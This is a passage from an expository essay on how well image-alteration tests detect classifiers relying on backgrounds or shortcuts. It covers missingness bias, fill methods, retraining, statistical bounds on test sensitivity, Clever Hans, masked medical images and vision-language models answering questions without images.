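
These shares are not false-negative rates, however, because neither the 15-colour verdict nor the 3-colour one is ground truth. All twelve extra colours are fully saturated. If a network recognizes a bird on grey but not on lime green or fuchsia, the failure may come from the new colour rather than from the loss of the original background, so some of the 1,467 extra flags may be false alarms.

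The larger set uses the same boxes and rules as the smaller one, so it can miss the same cases. The shark classifier might treat aqua, teal, blue and navy as water. Filling the box with any of these would raise its certainty to 1.00 and violate MR-1, but the other eleven colours would not, and the majority decides the result. Nobody knows how many such cases are among the predictions that neither set flagged.

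### Backgrounds that point to another label

Replacing the background with a flat colour removes its support for the right label without adding support for a wrong one. Suppose a classifier gives "duck" 3 points for a duck and 4 for a pond, and gives "hen" 5 points for a farmyard. A duck on plain grey scores 3 to 0 and keeps its label, so the prediction satisfies MR-2. In a farmyard, the same duck would be labelled "hen", by 5 points to 3. Under the broad standard, the original prediction for the duck on a pond is a false negative, because the pond contributed to it and the test did not flag it.

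The 2019 preprint used 38 alterations per picture, 24 of which moved or blended the object into one of 12 new scenes. In a separate experiment, Tian and colleagues cut an eggnog out of one photograph and put it in place of a cup in another, and the classifier predicted "can opener" with a probability of 0.9987. The 2021 version of the test kept only the three flat colours as backgrounds.

Adding a second kind of alteration can expose many more failures. In *Object-based Metamorphic Testing through Image Structuring* (2020), three classifiers misrecognized an average of 1,697 images from one family of alterations, and a second family added another 1,517. The second family had a higher failure rate, 39% compared with 23%, so the increase did not come only from running more tests. Several altered images may come from the same original, though, so these counts do not measure how many predictions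 wrongly passed the first family's tests.

### What a blank patch does to a network

Even with an exact outline and a stricter threshold, the patch would still add something new to the picture. Jain, Salman and colleagues named the resulting distortion in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022). They blacked out small squares in 10,000 ImageNet pictures and recorded the answers of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which needs a value for every pixel because it slides small filters across the image. When they hid half of each picture at random, the answers shifted towards a few labels such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Once a quarter of the picture was black, the changed answers were mostly unrelated in meaning to the original ones. The network often changed its answer even when the researchers hid the least important squares first.

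A patch that makes a picture look more like a crossword lowers the probability of the original label. Under MR-1, that drop counts as evidence that the network used the object, so this bias tends to produce false negatives. Under MR-2 it tends to produce false positives, because the label may change even though the object was sufficient. The high precision of MR-2 in the manual check does not rule this out, because the students judged only the altered pictures. For a photograph that really shows a carton, the effects reverse, and the patch may raise certainty under MR-1 and help preserve the label under MR-2.

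The size of the effect in Tian and colleagues' test is hard to estimate. A scatter of black squares looks more like a crossword than a single rectangle does, and Jain and colleagues found less bias with very large squares. In their experiment closest to Tian and colleagues' test, Jain and colleagues blacked out the people in 21,634 COCO pictures and checked whether a ResNet-50 still reported the same other objects, such as furniture or vehicles. Its answers changed more than those of a second type of network, whose input could leave out the people without painting over them. Some of the difference may be due to how much each network uses people as context, rather than to the blacking out.

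Other fill colours don't remove the bias. Jain and colleagues obtained similar results when they used the dataset's average colour, a random colour for each picture or a random colour for each pixel, and when they tested a version of VGG16. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) reaches a related conclusion about tests that hide pixels and measure the drop in a network's output. Part of the drop comes from the lost information and part from the unfamiliar look of the altered picture, and the drop alone doesn't show how much comes from each.

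More recent work shows the same problem in medicine. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a network that correctly answers "tumour" for a brain scan but switches to "healthy" when they black out irrelevant areas, although the tumour is still visible. They measure the bias by comparing how often the network gives each answer before and after the blanking:

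bias = Σ q(c) · ln[q(c) / p(c)], summed over all labels c,

where p(c) is the share of original pictures that receive label c and q(c) is the share of blanked pictures that do. If a network answers "tumour" and "healthy" equally often at first, but "healthy" 90% of the time after blanking, the bias is 0.9 · ln 1.8 + 0.1 · ln 0.2, or about 0.37. If the shares stay equal, the bias is zero. It would also be zero if half the tumours became "healthy" and half the healthy scans became "tumour", since the total for each answer would not change. A low value is therefore reassuring about the network's overall behaviour, but it cannot certify the test of a particular prediction.

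### More natural fills

The obvious remedy is to fill the hole with something less conspicuous. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) says researchers do not agree on the best way to erase information from an image. It lists blurring as a good candidate, along with inpainting, in which a program invents plausible content for the hole.

Blurring reduces the bias but leaves some of the information. Jain and colleagues could still roughly tell the label of some pictures after blurring them entirely, and blurred water is still blue, so the shark classifier would still satisfy MR-2. *IBO* (2024), which compares fills for microscope images of tissue, describes another fill, which gives each hidden pixel a random value from the picture's own range of colours. This looks more natural than a black patch, but in the shark picture most of those values would be blue.

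Inpainting would improve one half of the test. If a program replaces the shark and its box with more sea, the share of water rises to 100%, the classifier becomes more certain, and its prediction fails MR-1. But when the program fills in the surroundings of the shark, it will probably generate sea again, because sharks and sea also appear together in its training pictures. The label then stays the same, and the prediction satisfies MR-2. A more realistic fill is more likely to restore the correlation that the tester wanted to break.

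The choice of fill can change the outcome of an evaluation. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, studied tests that rank explanation methods by hiding the pixels each method marks as important. The fills in use range from an average colour to inpainting, and they led to conflicting rankings. Blücher and colleagues found a way to make the rankings consistent across 40 fills, but consistent rankings do not show what a single prediction rested on.

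### Many backgrounds

Placing the object in many different scenes addresses the farmyard problem, but a failure in one scene is hard to interpret. If the pond in the scoring example gave no points, the original prediction would rest only on the duck, but the farmyard would still outscore the duck 5 to 3. This failure would show that the classifier is sensitive to farmyards, which is useful to know, but not that the original prediction used the pond.

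False alarms also accumulate. If a sound prediction has a 1% chance of failing in any one scene because of a clumsy edge or an unnatural size, and the chances are independent, about 11% of sound predictions will fail in at least one of 12 scenes. A majority vote would prevent most of these alarms, but it would again miss failures that appear against only one background.

### Retraining, correction and removal without a fill

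Another approach is remove-and-retrain (ROAR), in which researchers hide parts of the training pictures and train a new copy of the network on what remains, so that it becomes familiar with blank patches. When Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half of the squares hidden, it changed its answers much less often on blanked pictures. But the retrained network is a different network, so results for it may not apply to the one a developer wants to test.

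A retrained network can also learn to use whatever evidence is left. Suppose the original classifier uses only ducks. A copy trained on pictures with the ducks hidden will learn from the ponds. Its success will show that ponds carry information about the label, but not that the original used them. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) notes that the method's developers had already recognized redundant features as a possible source of confusion, though they had not observed such a case in practice.

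The shape of the hole can give away the answer as well. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained a network on black-and-white masks that marked which pixels an explanation method considered important, without any of the pixels themselves. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures with ten labels, it reached an accuracy of almost 80%, compared with 85% for full pictures. They explain the leak with an identity from information theory,

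I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′),

in which C is the label, M the mask, x′ the picture after filling, and I the amount that one quantity reveals about another. The left side is what a retrained network can learn about the label from the filled picture. It consists of the information in the remaining pixels, plus the information in the mask, minus whatever the mask could still add for someone who has already seen the filled picture. A flat colour makes the mask plainly visible, so the last term is close to zero and the mask's information counts in full. If the holes are duck-shaped, a retrained network can answer "duck" from the hole.

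Rong and colleagues therefore replace each hidden pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours (1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one) and add a little noise. This makes the mask harder to detect. It also made retraining nearly unnecessary when they compared explanation methods. The rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84 when they hid the most important pixels first and 0.94 when they hid the least important first, compared with 0.15 and 0.09 for flat fills. In the shark picture, however, the average would spread blue from the edges of the box across the whole background, and the prediction would satisfy MR-2 again.

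Sridhar and colleagues correct the network's outputs without changing the network. They fit a linear formula that converts the scores for a blanked picture into new scores, choosing its coefficients so that the resulting label matches that of the full picture as often as possible. This takes little compute and often reduced the bias at least as much as retraining, although retraining worked best on the brain scans. Using the correction to repair MR-1 and MR-2 is rather circular, because it assumes that the label should stay the same, which is what the test is supposed to determine. It would probably lead to more flags under MR-1 and fewer under MR-2, without showing which changed verdicts were right. For ImageNet's 1,000 labels, the full formula would also have about a million coefficients, and Sridhar and colleagues warn that it can overfit when there are many labels.

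Some networks don't need a fill. A vision transformer cuts the picture into small patches, converts each one into a list of numbers called a token, and can process any subset of the tokens. Jain and colleagues dropped the tokens for the hidden region, and the bias largely disappeared. Tian and colleagues could not do this because their 21 classifiers are all convolutional networks. Dropping tokens also has a drawback at the edge of an object, where a patch contains both shark and water. Jain and colleagues drop the whole patch in such cases, which removes some water along with the shark. A classifier whose certainty depends on the amount of water would then become less certain, and its prediction would satisfy MR-1.

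## What a record without detected failures supports

A classifier that uses only water can satisfy both relations, so a pass does not prove that a prediction rests on the object. A long record without failures still seems to count for something, and people often argue from it like this:

1. The test examined many of the model's predictions and flagged none.
2. If more than a few of them had the fault, the test would have flagged some.
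3. At most a few of them therefore have the fault.
4. The model's future predictions will resemble the ones tested.
5. A model that rarely has this fault is reliable.

A record without detected failures supports the conclusion that the model is reliable only if the test would have flagged any faults that existed. This is harder to confirm than the fact that the test flagged nothing, because it depends on the test's sensitivity, which Tian and colleagues did not measure.

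The last step also uses "reliable" too broadly. Grote, Genin and Sullivan list several other ways an accurate model can fail in *Reliability in Machine Learning*. The world may change, as when the COVID-19 virus mutated and many of its early symptoms lost their predictive value, or an attacker may alter the input in ways people cannot see. A classifier that never uses the background can still fail in these ways.

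An argument of the same form works well for accuracy. If someone tests a finished classifier on N fresh photographs drawn at random, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a misleading result:

P(|measured accuracy − true accuracy| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2Nt²).

With 10,000 photographs, the chance that the measured accuracy is off by two percentage points or more is below 0.1%. This guarantee covers only photographs from the same source, and Grote and colleagues stress that the test photographs must not have been used to choose the model. It holds however the classifier arrives at its answers, so it can also apply to a classifier that uses only ponds. The test can measure accuracy because every photograph comes with the right label, which exposes every wrong answer, but there is no accompanying record of what the classifier used.

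### What one pass tells us

Let π be the share of predictions that have the fault, s the test's sensitivity and c its specificity. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an unflagged prediction is faulty:

P(faulty | unflagged) = π(1 − s) / [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)c].

The numerator is the share of all predictions that are faulty but unflagged. The denominator adds the share that are sound and unflagged. Suppose 300 of 1,000 predictions are faulty and specificity is 0.98, so that 686 of the 700 sound predictions are unflagged.

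| Sensitivity | Faulty and unflagged | Sound and unflagged | Faulty share of unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 294 | 686 | 30% |
| 0.20 | 240 | 686 | 26% |
| 0.50 | 150 | 686 | 18% |
| 0.80 | 60 | 686 | 8% |
| 0.95 | 15 | 686 | 2% |

At a sensitivity of 0.95, a pass is good evidence against a fault, since it lowers the probability of one from 30% to 2%. At 0.20, a pass barely lowers that probability. At 0.02, the test flags faulty and sound predictions equally often, so a pass provides no evidence.

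The result also depends on how common the fault is. If only 5% of predictions are faulty, an unflagged one has a 4% chance of being faulty even at a sensitivity of 0.20. That chance is low almost entirely because faults are assumed to be rare.

### Three hundred tests without a flag

A record of many tests without a flag puts an upper bound on r, the share of all the model's predictions that the test would flag, and this bound does not require a guess about π. If a tester draws 300 predictions at random, the chance that none is flagged is (1 − r)^300, which is at most about 4.9% if r is 1% or more. After 300 tests without a flag, r is therefore below about 1% at 95% confidence. For n tests, the bound is about 3/n.

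This is a bound on flags. The faulty predictions that the test catches make up a share πs of all predictions, and this cannot exceed r, so

π ≤ r/s.

If 300 tests detect no failures, the upper limit on the true fault rate is about 5% when sensitivity is 0.2 and just over 1% when it is 0.95. At a sensitivity of 0.2, a tester could lower the limit to 1% by running 1,500 tests. If sensitivity is unknown, it could be close to zero, so no number of tests is enough to set a limit.

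Scorzato's *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning* distinguishes statistical from systematic uncertainties. Statistical uncertainties have a known distribution, so standard methods can handle them. All others are systematic, and scientists can estimate them only by adding assumptions. The sampling error from choosing 300 predictions is statistical, and a larger sample reduces it. The uncertainty about failures the test cannot detect is systematic, and repeating the test does not reduce it.

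The bound also fails if developers have used the test to improve the model. Suppose they train a network until MR-1 stops flagging its predictions. The network might learn to use the object, but it might instead learn to be less certain when an image contains a large patch of flat colour. In the second case, it would satisfy MR-1 while relying on the background as much as before, and the test's sensitivity for this network would be close to zero. Developers can also contaminate a test indirectly. Scorzato points out that most research on deep networks relies on a few popular datasets, such as ImageNet, and that even reading an article whose results come from a dataset can influence the design of a new network.

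### How many of NASNetLarge's predictions are faulty?

None of the 21 models that Tian and colleagues tested had a clean record, but a low rate of flags leaves the same uncertainty. NASNetLarge labelled about 41,340 pictures correctly, and MR-1 flagged 826 of these predictions. The students checked 311 of the flags and judged 202 (65%) to be justified. If the same share applies to the rest, about 537 of the 826 flags are justified. Dividing 537 by the recall gives the total number of faulty predictions.

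| Recall | Faulty predictions | Missed by the test | Share of correct predictions that are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 537 | 0 | 1.3% |
| 90% | 597 | 60 | 1.4% |
| 50% | 1,074 | 537 | 2.6% |
| 10% | 5,370 | 4,833 | 13.0% |

The published counts are compatible with fault rates of both 1.4% and 13%, and a developer might accept the first but reject the second. They are also compatible with 99%, the rate if all 40,514 unflagged predictions were faulty. Nobody would expect that, but ruling it out requires information beyond the number of flags.

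Sampling error in the precision matters much less. With 311 of the 826 flags checked, the number that are real failures is probably between about 500 and 570. The students could have removed this uncertainty by checking the remaining 515 flags, but that would not have made the recall any clearer.

Comparisons between models have the same weakness, because they assume the test is equally sensitive for each model. MR-1 flagged 222 of MobileNet's roughly 35,170 correct predictions. At a precision of 63.8%, about 142 of these are real failures, or 0.4% of its correct predictions, compared with 1.3% for NASNetLarge, so MobileNet appears about three times better. But if recall is 90% for NASNetLarge and 20% for MobileNet, the true rates are 1.4% and 2.0%, and MobileNet is worse.

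The order reverses if MobileNet's recall is less than about 31% of NASNetLarge's. A gap that large may be unlikely, but some difference is plausible. If flat colours easily disturb a network, it will tend to lose certainty when a patch covers the object, whatever features it was using, and so will pass MR-1 more often. MobileNet had the highest rate of MR-2 violations, as we would expect if flat colours easily disturb it, but a real dependence on backgrounds would also explain that rate.

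### Why people could check the flags but not the passes

The two students each spent about 15 hours judging the altered pictures and agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa score of 0.955 (1 is complete agreement). Their agreement is good evidence about the pictures, but not about which features the network used.

What a flag shows depends largely on the quality of the altered picture. If the object is gone and the classifier's confidence in the label has not dropped, the classifier must be getting the label from something else in the altered picture. It may still have used the object in the original, as the toy classifier f = O or B does. Under the narrow standard, such flags are false positives, and the number of true positives for NASNetLarge would be lower than 537.

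The same question settles almost nothing about a pass. If the students had looked at the shark picture with its box filled in, they would have agreed that the shark was gone and that the alteration was well made, but the fall in the classifier's certainty would have looked the same as if it had used the shark. The students could have found passes where the test was invalid because the alteration had gone wrong, for example because a second object was still visible. The remaining passes would still have included both sound predictions and misses, and no one could have told them apart by looking.

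### The predictions called "reliable"

Tian and colleagues' accuracy tables label unflagged predictions "Reliable". The tables treat each relation separately, so the same prediction can be reliable under one and unreliable under the other. For NASNetLarge, 3,251 correct predictions violated only MR-2 and therefore count as reliable under MR-1. A third pair of columns counts a prediction as unreliable only if it violates both relations, so 3,694 predictions that violated only one are counted as reliable.

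The tables also give each model's accuracy before and after removing the flagged predictions, both correct and incorrect. Removing the predictions flagged by MR-2 raised the accuracy of the 18 ImageNet models by an average of 8.84 percentage points. Tian and colleagues conclude that such predictions bias model evaluation, and recommend removing them to make comparisons fair.

Accuracy rises whenever a group with below-average accuracy is removed. NASNetLarge was right on 49.44% of the predictions that violated MR-2 and 88.40% of the others, so removing the violations raised its accuracy from 82.68% to 88.40%. Removing blurred photographs would probably have a similar effect. Many wrong predictions also score only slightly above a second label, so almost any disturbance, including a grey background, can change them.

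Above all, the gain in accuracy is not evidence about misses. A prediction that rests on the pond is correct whenever the duck is on a pond, so thousands of such predictions could remain in the "reliable" group without lowering its accuracy. In one case, the COCO version of ResNet-50, the predictions that violated MR-1 were right more often (41.66%) than the others (34.17%). Tian and colleagues respond that flagged predictions may be a concern even when they are accurate. That seems right, but it also means that high accuracy cannot show that the unflagged predictions are sound.

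Removing flagged pictures probably does not make comparisons fairer. It narrows the gap between NASNetLarge and MobileNet from 12.3 points to 5.8, but it also removes about 15% of the pictures for one model and 31% for the other, so each model is scored on a different, easier set. The new gap would fairly measure performance without the fault only if the test had detected nearly all the faulty predictions of both models, or if the ones it missed did not favour either model.

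### Clever Hans

The horse Clever Hans is a famous example of a clean record from an insensitive test. In Berlin in 1904, he answered sums by tapping a hoof, for strangers as well as his owner, von Osten. A group of thirteen men, including a circus manager, a zoo director and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, investigated whether anyone was using tricks. Different members watched von Osten's head, eyes and hands while the circus manager watched the whole man, and none of them saw a signal. On 12 September they reported that deliberate signs were out of the question, and that unintentional signs of any familiar kind were also excluded. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) includes their report and an extract from their records.

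In his later account of the inquiry, Stumpf wrote that he had not believed a horse could perceive movements that escaped the sharp eyes of a circus manager. This result therefore rested on his assumption that their test would have detected any visible signal.

One part of the inquiry came closer to a real test. A man gave Hans a number while von Osten was away. Von Osten then returned and, without knowing the number, asked the horse to do a calculation with it. Hans nearly always tapped the original number instead of the result. This may be because, according to the records, the man had mistakenly told Hans to repeat the number in the first two of the five trials. The published report mentions that the group ran tests in which the questioner did not know the answer, but it does not give the results.

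That autumn, Pfungst, who worked with Stumpf, centred the investigation on such trials. He showed Hans numbered cards and varied whether the questioner could see them. Hans was right 98% of the time when the questioner knew the number and 8% when nobody did. In another experiment, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered a number to the horse, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 right, compared with 29 of 31 when the men knew the answer.

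Tests with large blinders then showed that the cue was visual. Hans answered 89% of questions correctly when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not. Pfungst eventually spotted the signal, a slight upward jerk of the head that questioners unknowingly made when the taps reached the right number. Pfungst could get any of the horse's usual responses by making such movements on purpose, without asking a question.

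If the fault being tested for is reliance on the questioner, the September result was a false negative. Stumpf insisted that the group had only denied that there were tricks and had never declared that Hans could think. They may well have been right about the tricks, since Stumpf continued to regard von Osten as honest. Many readers of the report nevertheless took it as confirmation of the horse's intelligence. Longer observation would not have helped much. Thousands of spectators had missed the signal over many months, and even people who later knew what to look for said they could see nothing.

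An earlier set of blinders, smaller and badly fitted, nearly hid the fact that Hans needed to see people to answer correctly. In 39 of 108 trials, nobody could tell whether he had seen past the blinders, and he was right in 72% of these. Von Osten counted them as trials in which Hans could not see, which brings the success rate "without sight" to about 53%. The box around the shark has the same defect, because it leaves some of the cue in view.

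Machine-learning researchers now use "Clever Hans" as a name for models that rely on shortcuts, as *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* explains. In *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025) pair the horse with an example of the opposite mistake, missing an ability that an animal has. Dogs seemed unable to keep track of a hidden reward until researchers found that the container used to move it was distracting them. Similarly, a network could recognize ducks but fail MR-2 because a grey background disrupts its predictions.

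### Severe tests

In *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)*, the philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo (2026) writes that data that agree with a claim are poor evidence for it if the method was practically incapable of finding flaws in the claim, even if they exist. This is the weak version of a general requirement she calls severity. Applying it doesn't require a prior estimate of how common faults are, but it does require some idea of what the test would have shown if the claim had been false.

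MR-1 is not a severe test of the claim that the water classifier uses the shark, because filling the box always removes some water. If another classifier used only a photographer's signature in the corner, filling the box would leave the signature untouched. The drop in certainty that MR-1 predicts would then not occur, unless the patch itself lowered the certainty. Because the same test can be severe for one shortcut but worthless for another, there is good reason to doubt any single figure for its sensitivity.

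*On the importance of severely testing deep learning models of cognition*, by Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, applies Mayo's requirement to the claim that deep networks recognize objects as people do. In one of the paper's examples, as Mayo describes it, people and networks learned categories that depended on how an object's parts were arranged. Both did well on new objects with the same arrangement. When the researchers kept the parts but changed the arrangement, putting below what had been above, people changed their answers and the networks did not. The earlier agreement was poor evidence of a shared method, since a network that used only the parts would have agreed just as well.

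Bowers gives a more recent example in a comment on Mayo's post. A model called Centaur predicted human behaviour better than existing psychological models in 159 of 160 experiments. All 160 comparisons measured how well it predicted held-out data, and none changed the task to test a hypothesis about how the model worked. When Bowers and others changed the materials, Centaur could often recall 256 digits in a memory test on which people manage about seven. The journal that had published the model declined to print this criticism, on the grounds that Centaur's developers had not presented it as a theory and that nobody should expect it to match people in extreme situations.

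The editor is right that a record of good predictions can support a claim about prediction without supporting one about mechanism. The dispute is then about which claim readers will draw from the record. With image classifiers, they may mistake a low rate of flags for a claim about which features the model uses.

### What a good record is still worth

Passing a test is still some evidence that a prediction is sound if the test flags faulty predictions even slightly more often than sound ones. Several passes can add up to strong evidence, even if each test is weak. Suppose again that 30% of predictions are faulty and that each test has a sensitivity of 0.2 and a specificity of 0.98. A prediction that passes one test has a 26% chance of being faulty. If the tests err independently, the chance falls to 13% after five passes and 5% after ten.

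Independent tests are hard to design. If ten tests all leave some water in the picture, they will all miss the shark classifier's reliance on water, and the tenth pass will add nothing to the first. The thousands of people who watched Hans were in effect repeating one test. Pfungst's trials were better evidence because he changed different things, first what the questioner knew and then what the horse could see. A varied set of tests is better evidence than a large number of similar ones, although it can still miss something nobody has thought to test.

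A pass also means more on a test that other models have failed than on one that no model has failed. Wichmann (2023), in *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, replies to Bowers and colleagues that networks do fail many psychological tests but have also overcome some past failures. For example, they used to rely on texture, and some now favour shape about as much as people do. A test that exposed the earlier reliance on texture can detect at least one form of it.

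Some philosophers would go further and trust a model on its record without knowing what it uses. Grote and colleagues discuss this position, which is called computational reliabilism. It holds that we are justified in trusting a model with a history of correct outputs if there are safeguards such as formal checks, tests under varied conditions, a record of use in practice and expert judgement. This is a reasonable way to support the claim that a classifier will keep giving the right labels, but how far the claim extends depends on the conditions in the record. For example, a classifier that uses only ponds can have an excellent record at a nature reserve and still fail on a farm.

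Others require more than a record without detected failures. According to Grote and colleagues, Vandenburgh argues that a model gives us knowledge only if it registers the right features and would also predict correctly in counterfactual situations. Buijsman requires reliability only within a local range of circumstances, but the range must be wide enough to rule out an accidental connection between input and output. By this standard, the verdict on the pond classifier depends on whether the range includes lawns. Duede doubts that we can assess networks as we assess scientific instruments, because that would require access to their internal procedure.

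Testers cannot reasonably be expected to estimate sensitivity without making assumptions. Scorzato argues that every error estimate depends on assumptions that data cannot fully justify, and that Newton's laws were tested for more than two centuries before physicists found their limits. But the bounds above do not require an exact figure. A tester with good grounds for thinking that sensitivity is at least 0.2 for the kinds of background use that matter in the application could infer from 300 clean tests that the fault rate is below about 5%.

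## What removing the relevant evidence reveals and misses

The simplest way to test whether a model can succeed without the relevant evidence is to remove all of it from a dataset and compare the model's accuracy with chance. MR-1 does something similar for one prediction at a time, but it checks only whether certainty has fallen. If a classifier still tells ducks from hens better than chance after every bird has been removed, it must be using something else in the pictures.

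Such a result could support three different claims:

- Irrelevant information that goes along with the label is available in the data.
- A model can use that information.
- This model did use it for its ordinary predictions, when the relevant evidence was present.

Success without the evidence shows at most the first two claims. The classifier that uses the pond only as a backup answers "duck" for an empty pond, although the pond played no part in its answer to the full photograph. The third claim is therefore narrower than reliance as defined earlier, which also counts unused backups. *Mirage Probes* (2026) compares models' answers with and without an image, but treats matching answers only as a proxy because the output alone does not show whether a model used the image.

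### Models that can ignore the evidence but don't

Language researchers encountered the gap between the second and third claims some years ago, in work on natural language inference (NLI). In this task, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise supports the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The hypothesis alone should not be enough to decide, yet classifiers trained only on hypotheses beat chance on popular datasets because the wording sometimes reveals the label. This result does not show that NLI models trained on both sentences ignore the premise.

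*Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022), by Srikanth and Rudinger, tests that conclusion. They took examples that a model had labelled correctly from partial input, edited the context that model hadn't seen so that the right label changed, and gave the edited examples to models trained on the full input. A model that ignored the context would have kept the old label. The full-input models did use the context, even when the rest of the example strongly suggested a different label. A model trained on both the premise and the hypothesis can learn from either, whereas one that never sees the premise in training has to learn from the wording of the hypothesis.

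The title's "they don't" turned out to be too general. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extends the experiment to more tasks and datasets and finds that full-input models may still rely on such clues, depending on the task and the data. The third claim therefore needs to be tested separately for each model.

### Chest X-rays without lungs

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, removed the relevant evidence from medical images. They used 93,203 chest X-rays from a collection called PadChest and looked at five conditions, among them pneumonia, an enlarged heart, and effusion, which is fluid around the lungs. They made five versions of every image:

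- the full image
- the image with the lungs blacked out along their outline
- the image with a box around the lungs blacked out
- only the lungs, cut out along their outline
- only the contents of the box

They then trained a standard convolutional network, DenseNet-121, separately on each version and tested each network on all five.

Their measure is the AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen image with the condition higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

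When the training and test images had the same masking, the AUC for effusion was between 0.85 and 0.93, even when the mask hid the whole lung box. For pneumonia it was at least 0.74. A simple model given only the patient's sex, year of birth and the direction of the X-ray beam reached 0.72 for effusion and 0.60 for pneumonia, so the unmasked part of the image probably contains predictive information beyond those three facts.

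Training on masked images and testing on them answer different questions.

| Trained on | Tested on | What a high AUC shows |
|---|---|---|
| No lungs | No lungs | The rest of the image carries information about the label, and this kind of network can learn to use it |
| Full images | No lungs | A network trained in the ordinary way can use that information when the lungs are missing |
| Full images | Full images | Nothing about which part of the image the network used |

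The second row matters more to a hospital because it covers the network the hospital would install. For all five conditions, the networks trained on full images did better on images without lungs than on images with only the lungs. On images of only the lungs, cut out along their outline, the networks' AUC for effusion, pneumonia and one other condition was near or below 0.5.

Even this does not establish the third claim. A network may use the lungs when they are visible and rely on the rest of the image only when they are hidden. The comparison is also uneven, because an image showing only the lungs is mostly black, and the black area can impair a network's predictions. When Sourget and colleagues gradually widened the visible area around the lungs, the AUC recovered to nearly its level for full images. The networks therefore seem to use something close to the lungs or at their edge.

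Some of what remains in an image after the lungs are removed is legitimate evidence. Effusion collects in the space around the lungs, so cutting them out along their outline may leave signs of it, and the heart also stays in view. Sourget and colleagues therefore asked a radiology resident with five years of experience to name the conditions in 75 images, three for each combination of condition and masking. If the resident could still make the diagnosis without seeing the lungs, the network might be using the same signs.

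In the images without lungs, the resident found 2 of the 35 instances of the conditions. Both were in images where the lungs had been removed by outline rather than by box, and one was an enlarged heart that was still visible. The networks therefore probably used clues that doctors do not. This is weak evidence on its own, however, because only one person took part, the resident did not know the direction of the beam, and even the full images were difficult. An expert who sees nothing also cannot rule out a real sign that is too faint for people to see, just as the spectators who saw no signal could not rule one out for Clever Hans.

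Testing on a second collection of X-rays was also inconclusive. Networks trained on images with the lungs removed had an AUC close to 0.5 for most conditions, as one would expect if they had learned quirks of the first collection. But networks trained only on the lungs often did as badly. For effusion, their AUC was 0.53, compared with 0.63 for the networks trained without lungs.

### A shortcut inside the relevant region

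Sourget and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye, in which doctors look for glaucoma by examining the optic disc. This time the result looked reassuring. Networks trained and tested without the disc performed close to chance, with an AUC of 0.58 when the mask followed the disc's outline and 0.44 when a box covered it. With only the disc, the AUC was 0.78, higher than the 0.68 for full images.

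They then slightly enlarged the visible area around the disc, but only in the images with glaucoma. For the network trained on discs alone, the smallest enlargement they tried raised the AUC to 1.0. The network evidently responds to the size of the region it can see. Disc size alone is not a sign of glaucoma. Doctors compare it with the size of the cup, a hollow in the disc's centre.

Removing the disc cannot expose this shortcut, because it removes both the misleading feature and the real evidence. By the definitions used so far, disc size is an object-relevant feature, so a test for background use should not flag it. A hospital would still want to know that the model relies on disc size, particularly because disc size varies between populations.

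### Questions answered without any image

Removal can be more complete with models that answer written questions about pictures. A tester can keep the question and leave out the whole image, which removes everything visual, including the background and the shape of the mask. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "mirage" for a plausible answer about an image that is missing or unrelated to the question.

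They took the term from an experiment earlier in 2026, in which researchers tested four leading models of the time on six benchmarks, with and without the images. The instructions stayed the same and didn't tell the models when an image was missing. Without images, the models kept on average 70–80% of their accuracy. They also described images that did not exist. One model, asked to estimate the size of a crowd in a missing photograph, answered 98 people.

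Part of the retained accuracy is luck, because most of the questions were multiple-choice. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) corrects for this with the formula

ρ = (a_blind − c) / (a_image − c),

where a_blind and a_image are the accuracies without and with the image, and c is the accuracy of random guessing. For one small model, two benchmarks looked almost identical before the correction, with 83% and 85% of accuracy retained. After it, the figures were 27% and 66%. In the mirage experiment, GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% with images and 47.9% without them on MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of academic questions with four options each. It therefore kept 63% of its accuracy, but only 45% of its accuracy above chance.

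To find out how much a model can infer from the questions alone, the same researchers took a language model with 3 billion parameters, which is small by current standards and cannot process images. They trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. It beat all the leading multimodal models and human radiologists on test questions that had never been public.

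This result is strong evidence for the first two claims, that the questions contain enough information for a high score and that a model can learn to use it. It is much weaker evidence about the larger models that the text-only model beat, since nobody had trained those on this benchmark's questions with the images removed. The larger models may have used the X-rays but misinterpreted them.

Ahmed and colleagues explain why training doesn't reliably prevent mirages. Standard training minimizes cross-entropy, a penalty that is large when a model gives the right answer a low probability. Let Q be the question, V the image and A the answer. The best model that ignores the image has a higher average penalty than the best model that uses it, by exactly

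I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V),

where H measures the remaining uncertainty about the answer. Suppose the image always settles a yes-or-no question. If the wording leaves the odds even, ignoring the image costs 1 bit per question. If the wording already makes "yes" 90% likely, it costs 0.47 bits, and at 99% it costs 0.08. The more the questions give away, the less a model gains in training from looking at the image.

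### Telling the model that the image is missing

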